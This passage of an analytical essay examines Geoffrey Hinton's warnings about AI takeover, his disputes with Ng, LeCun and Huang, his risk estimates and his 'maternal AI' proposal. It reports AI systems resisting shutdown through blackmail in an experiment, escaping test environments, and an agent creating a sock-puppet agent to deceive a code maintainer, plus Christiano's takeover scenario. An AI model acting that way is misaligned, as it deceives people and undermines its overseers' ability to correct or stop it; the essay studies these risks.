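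One riddle is thin evidence, though, and Hinton's argument depends on the words "really accurately". A perfect predictor would need to understand what it reads, but a model can get many words right by cruder means. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw mostly "unreliable mimicry" in the models of the time, in comments that appear in Downes's *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* Unreliability doesn't rule out understanding, since a student who understands algebra still makes mistakes. Hinton's argument requires only that models understand a good deal.

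Whether neural networks understand the world matters less for the danger than Hinton suggested. Marcus denied that they do, yet he wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that both he and Hinton were "really, deeply worried about AI". Ng thought that they do understand and was not worried about extinction. For takeover, the relevant ability is predicting what people will do and planning around it, which researchers can test without agreeing on what "understand" means.

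Consciousness matters even less to the argument, though Hinton's claims about it have become stronger. He told Pelley in 2023 that AI systems probably weren't conscious yet, in the sense of having much self-awareness. By 2025 he was saying that language models were "quite close" to people in consciousness, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. His former protégé Nick Frosst, who co-founded the AI company Cohere, placed their consciousness somewhere between that of a rock and a tree.

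### Ng's verdict and the quarrel over motives

Ng reported back in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, in the Halloween 2023 issue of his newsletter, The Batch. The people he had consulted worried that someone might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that AI might drive humans extinct without noticing, as humans have done to other species. He found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't prove it wouldn't, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find us and wipe us out. He also thought the fear was doing harm. Some high-school students had said they didn't want to work in AI because they didn't want to contribute to human extinction.

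Hinton had been making the subgoal argument in public since May. It gives a reason why an AI might work against people who try to stop it. Ng did not include this argument in the two worries he listed, and he did not reply to it in his letter.

Around the same time, Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He said lobbyists were using this fear to argue for damaging laws. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) opens with a summary saying that Big Tech is "lying", but none of its quotations from Ng contain that word.

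Hinton replied on X that Ng was alleging a conspiracy by big technology companies, and that his own departure from Google to speak freely about the threat was one "datapoint that does not fit." The post appears in Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). The reply was effective but narrow, because Ng had accused companies and lobbyists, and had written in his newsletter that many worried people were sincere. Hinton's departure shows at most that one worried person no longer had an employer to protect, and he later said he would have retired then anyway.

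The behaviour of other technology leaders is better evidence against Ng's charge. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were also dismissive. Some of the richest companies in the industry were therefore not using fear of extinction to keep out competitors, even if it would have worked. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the extinction statement, however, which is consistent with Ng's charge.

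Control would be useful for nearly any goal whether or not Hinton and the companies are sincere, so their sincerity doesn't affect the strength of his argument.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a better version of Ng's complaint. He told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to ban open research and open-source models to protect their businesses. That could be true even if nobody was lying. In another post, which VentureBeat reported, LeCun said that some technology leaders were sincerely worried but wrong, and that they thought they were fit to build AI but ordinary people were not. LeCun's employer also had an interest, since Meta was giving its models away and stood to lose from such a ban. But his argument is about the laws that the warnings might lead to, which could be bad even if the warnings are correct.

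Bengio had just written in a Canadian newspaper that the major risks were keeping him up at night. The week before, he, Hinton and 22 others had proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The proposal was more definite than anything Hinton had offered in May, although it would only fund a search for solutions.

### How much detail does a warning owe?

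Ng is right that nobody should have to prove extinction impossible. But his comparison with aliens fails because nobody has found any aliens or is trying to bring them here, while companies are openly trying to build AI smarter than people. Researchers can also test parts of Hinton's argument, as they later did in studies of blackmail and persuasion by AI.

A sceptic can argue that takeover is unlikely without proving it impossible. Suppose that takeover requires AI to become much smarter than people, then to seek control, and then to succeed. As an illustration, someone who gives each step a 20% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, would put the chance of takeover at 0.8%. At 50% per step, it would be 12.5%. Ng could have answered Hinton by saying which step he thought unlikely and why.

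A warning needs to be more specific when it is used to justify stronger measures. To justify his request in May for more safety research, Hinton needed only a plausible mechanism and no good reason to think the chance negligible, and he had supplied about that much. Supporters of a law requiring licences for large models, which Ng feared, would need to show much more than "it could happen", including which models are dangerous and how a licence would make them safer. A warning should also give some idea of what would count against it. Ng's complaint is fair on this point, because Hinton said little in 2023 about what evidence would have reassured him.

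### The rematch in 2026

Hinton and Ng met again on 5 August 2026 at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, on a panel with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. "It should be clear by now that we don't all agree," Hinton said, according to WAV Group's *AI Legends* (2026). He and Ng also disagreed about who had led Google Brain in its early days.

Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Hinton could now point to recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments, and to University of Toronto research on a new kind of computer worm. An ordinary worm looks for the same security flaw on every machine, but this one uses a language model to find new flaws as it spreads. Hinton also had a clearer idea of what to do, which was to require companies by law to test powerful systems before release and give the government the results. He compared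 regulation to a steering wheel, whereas the industry prefers to call it a brake.

His timing had changed less. In March 2023 he had said general-purpose AI was 20 years away or less. More than three years later, in The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs*, he expected AI to be smarter than people at everything within "the next few to 20 years", and "probably less". The two milestones are not quite the same, but the outer limit had barely moved.

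Ng accepted that AI posed security risks but, according to Buntz, objected to the idea that generative AI was turning into "a separate species" and might take control of the world. He also blamed AI companies for spreading fear so that governments would restrict open models. Hinton distrusted the companies too. In March he had said that they were focused on short-term profits and not on where AI was heading (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*). He thought profit led companies to neglect the danger, whereas Ng thought it led them to exaggerate it. Both could be true of different companies, or of the same company speaking to different audiences.

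Ng now had an argument about the technology itself. He said that people have decades of accumulated context about their work, colleagues and surroundings, and that he saw no plausible way for AI to close that gap for "many decades". If he is right, the first step towards takeover is a long way off. But much of this context is in emails, documents and meetings, and companies are already giving AI agents access to those. In the blackmail experiment, a model worked out from a set of emails who was about to shut it down and what he had to hide.

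## What has Hinton said since his 2024 Nobel Prize?

On 8 October 2024, Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The citation, quoted in The Varsity's *U of T professor emeritus Geoffrey Hinton wins the Nobel Prize* (2025), does not mention the dangers of AI. The committee honoured work from the 1980s, including the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton developed with Terry Sejnowski. The units of a Boltzmann machine switch on and off partly at random, and its weights make some combinations more likely than others, following a formula that physicists use for the states of a gas. The machine learns by comparing how often two units are on together when it receives data with how often they are on together when it runs freely, then changing the weight between them in proportion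 to the difference.

Hinton hoped the prize would make people take him more seriously. When Adam Smith of the Nobel Prize website called him the night he won and asked about his fears, Hinton said he had no simple recipe for dealing with the threat of AI systems "getting out of control and taking over". He said people had the next few years to find out whether they could deal with it, and that governments should force the big companies to spend far more on safety research. He admired the biologists who agreed at Asilomar in the 1970s to limit genetic engineering, but he thought AI researchers would find agreement harder because AI has many more practical uses.

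He used his speech at the Nobel banquet on 10 December to criticize companies that chase short-term profits, as the title of BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”* indicates. He also called for urgent research on "how to prevent these new beings from wanting to take control" (Hinton, in *Geoffrey Hinton Nobel Prize laureate banquet speech*). He has worked since then on this problem, which differs from the question he raised in October of how people would keep control.

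### What his percentages mean

Hinton gave his best-known estimate on BBC radio on 27 December 2024. Asked whether he still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten, he replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%." The *Guardian* reported this as the chance of human extinction within thirty years. In April 2025 he gave CBS the same range for AI taking over, without a timeframe, and called it a wild guess. In the June 2025 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, he gave 10–20% as the chance that AIs would "wipe us out". He has also given a figure of 20% over twenty years, again as a gut feeling.

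These figures are less alike than they look because they cover different outcomes and periods. AI could take over without causing extinction, so anyone who thinks takeover is 15% likely should give a lower figure for extinction by that route. If the risk were the same every year, a 20% risk over thirty years would be about 14% over twenty, so 20% over twenty years is a noticeably higher estimate.

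Hinton has also used the figure of 50% in two unrelated ways. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded on 6 December, he saw a 50% chance that AI would become smarter than people between four and 19 years from then. This was a forecast about timing, not about takeover. At a question session in June 2024 held by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, he said that his own estimate of the existential threat was above 50%. He preferred to give 10–20% publicly because that took account of people he knew who thought the risk was lower.

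Nobody can check these figures against past takeovers, and Hinton has not derived them from a model. They do suggest that he considers the danger much too large to ignore but far from certain. In the December interview he called people "crazy" whether they were sure that all would be well or thought takeover inevitable. The difference between 10% and 20% means almost nothing. If people are still in charge in 2054, that won't show he was wrong, because his public figure makes that the most likely outcome. By September 2026 he was saying that the experts were guessing at the odds (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

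### AI as a mother

Hinton made the main addition to his account in August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. He said companies' attempts to keep AI submissive would fail because systems much smarter than people would find ways around any restriction. He argued that developers should instead build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby, because otherwise it would replace them.

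He had already used the comparison in the December 2024 interview, where he said a baby controlling its mother was the only good example he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He added that the two differ little in intelligence and that it had taken a lot of evolution to give the baby that control. Both points weaken the analogy, because the gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and us would be much larger than the gap between a mother and the adult her baby will become, and developers don't have millions of years to produce similar control.

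The proposal still has an advantage over keeping AI submissive. A restriction pits people's intelligence against the AI's, so it gets weaker as the AI gets smarter. An AI that wanted people to flourish would use its extra intelligence to help them. Hinton also argued that the maternal instinct would last, since a mother who could switch off her concern for her baby would refuse, knowing that the baby might die. Part of the older subgoal argument then works in people's favor, because if a capable AI protects its goals from being changed, it will protect a good goal as well as a bad one.

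The best objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI such a goal. Developers who could reliably make a system care about people could probably also make it accept being switched off, so the proposal depends on solving much of the problem it is meant to solve. Mistakes may also be harder to fix. People can tell a flawed but obedient AI to stop while they repair it. An AI that cared about people's safety but not enough about their freedom might resist the repair, for the same reason that the mother keeps her instinct.

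Hinton came closest to proposing a method in the December interview. He compared training an AI to raising a child, who learns mostly by imitation, and said that chatbots learn from everything their makers can get, including the diaries of serial killers. Better examples might well give a model better habits, but it is much less clear that those habits would last once the model was smarter than its trainers. Hinton is unsure too. At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he questioned whether a protective drive would last in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). That doubt weakens his argument about the mother who keeps her instinct. Yet he also says that people are finished unless AI learns to care about them, according to the headline of International Business Times UK's *AI Godfather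 Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). He is recommending something he thinks is necessary, though he is not confident that it can work.

Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same 2025 conference, objected to the goal itself. She thought Hinton had framed the matter wrongly, and she wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Her point is serious because a baby can get its mother's attention but doesn't decide where the family lives. If AI made the important decisions and people could not take them back, even a kind AI would have taken over. Hinton more or less accepts this. In a September 2026 interview with the *Atlantic*, which Ma reports, he said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often "take control away from us because that's the way to get stuff done".

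LeCun replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of an idea LeCun had long held, which is to build AI with fixed objectives that include submission to humans and empathy. The two men now agree that an AI's basic drives need to be designed, but still disagree about whether submission can be one of them.

### The warnings of 2026

On 16 September 2026, Hinton briefed US senators at a private, bipartisan meeting convened by Bernie Sanders. The other speakers included the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. In October he told the *Guardian* that people had "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating. His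 deadlines for action have become much shorter than his forecast for AI that is smarter than people, which still ran to 20 years that summer. A short deadline can be consistent with a long forecast, since laws take time and companies become harder to regulate as they grow, but he didn't explain why he chose one year.

In the *Atlantic* interview, he imagined an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people want less carbon dioxide so that they can live in a better world, and that getting rid of them "isn't probably what they intended".

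Retellings often leave out the second half of the example. That half implies that misunderstanding becomes less of a danger as AI improves, and that a system that would misread the instruction would also be less able to carry it out. The example also differs from the subgoal argument, which is that control is useful for nearly any goal, because killing people is a direct means to this particular goal. Hinton's larger worry is an AI that understands what people meant and doesn't care. He told the *Atlantic* that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal they have been given, not with our well-being.

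He also again compared regulation to a steering wheel, and said regulation isn't meant to stop people from developing things or getting rich. He wants independent evaluators to test models, and said the senators had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews the evidence that a new medicine is safe before its maker can sell it. The two comparisons don't quite match, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market, and a regulator like it could block AI models as well as steer their development.

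Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said of Hinton on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast that month, "All of his predictions have been wrong," and called the 10–20% figure "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton told the *Guardian* in response that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He added that rogue agents communicating with one another had seemed like science fiction a few years earlier, "and it's all happened".

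Huang is right that the number has no scientific derivation, and the bus comparison doesn't supply one. The comparison does show that a rough number can be enough to act on, since most people would also stay off the bus at 1%. But it fits awkwardly with Hinton's own position. He said in One Decision's *The AI threat no one knows how to stop* that he saw no chance of stopping AI development, so in his view people can't choose to stay off the bus.

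The day the *Guardian* published the interview, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked in an open letter for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. The body would also record every failure of containment. This proposal is much narrower than the 2023 statement on extinction, and it would show how often AI systems escape, which neither Hinton nor Ng had a record of in 2023. Hinton had argued for cooperation in Shanghai in July 2025, saying that no country wants AI to take over and that countries can share methods for making AI benevolent without sharing methods for making it smarter. That works only if the two kinds of method are separate. The training that makes chatbots polite also made them far more useful, which suggests that the methods overlap.

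Hinton's name also became attached to a forecast by Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November. Hinton hosted them, introduced the first and joined a closing conversation, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. Christiano said there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years, "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells (2026), in *Driverless*).

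Christiano also described how a takeover might go, which Hinton had mostly declined to do. An AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether AI, the government or the companies were to blame (Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He gave a small example of such behaviour from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, recounted by Field (2026) in *‘Sock puppets’*. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and a human maintainer stood in its way. The agent set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and vouch for the code. This is still a long way from outwitting a government, but it is closer to what Hinton feared in 2023 than the persuasion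 experiments are, because the AI chose to deceive someone to finish its task.

In his own remarks at the lectures, Hinton made familiar points. He said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different, and he compared human oversight of AI to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

### What changed after 2023

| | 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why AI would seek control | Control helps with nearly every goal | The same, with more stress on AI wanting to survive |
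| How it would get control | Manipulation and self-modifying code | The same, plus agents that cooperate and hide what they do |
| How likely | "Not inconceivable"; later, a best guess that machines would take over | Usually 10–20% |
| What to do | No simple solution; more safety research | AI that cares about people, independent tests, an international body |
| Slowing down | A pause is "utterly unrealistic" | Better than nothing, but not enough |

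The last row shows the clearest reversal. Hinton refused to sign the 2023 pause letter, but in October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. He still didn't believe that AI could be stopped, but he no longer treated that as a reason not to call for a ban.

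He also gave up on the idea that people could stay in charge by keeping AI submissive. In 2023 he doubted that engineers' guardrails would hold, but he still described the task as keeping control. Since August 2025 he has hoped instead that any AI that takes control will be kind.

Hinton was also one of 22 researchers behind a 2026 paper on what might happen if AI takes over AI research and sets off an "intelligence explosion", according to 이 (2026), in the Korean column *AI가 답했다 "인간을 없애라"*. They warned that progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The paper is about how little time people might have once digital systems begin to overtake them, whereas in 2023 Hinton had mainly explained why that would happen.

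### Two forecasts

In November 2016, Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. The Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to the *New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

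This defence has some merit. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than standard screening and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. But radiologists still made the decisions, and Hinton's advice about training radiologists treated reading scans as their whole job, which also includes performing procedures and advising other doctors.

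The second forecast has done much better. In October 2023 he told Pelley that in five years AI "may well be able to reason better than us". At the Nobel banquet in December 2024, he still described AI as better at modelling human intuition than human reasoning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that no method can compute the permanent, a function of a square table of numbers, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the table's size. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

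AI had solved a mathematical problem that had stumped human experts for more than four decades, with almost two years left in Hinton's five-year forecast. But his forecast wasn't limited to mathematics, and the rest of it is harder to assess because proofs are much easier to check than judgements about people or politics.

So Huang was wrong to say that all of Hinton's predictions had failed. Hinton has both overestimated and underestimated how fast AI would progress. He expected machines to replace radiologists sooner than they could, and until 2023 he thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 years away. That record gives no reason to think his 10–20% estimate is too high rather than too low.
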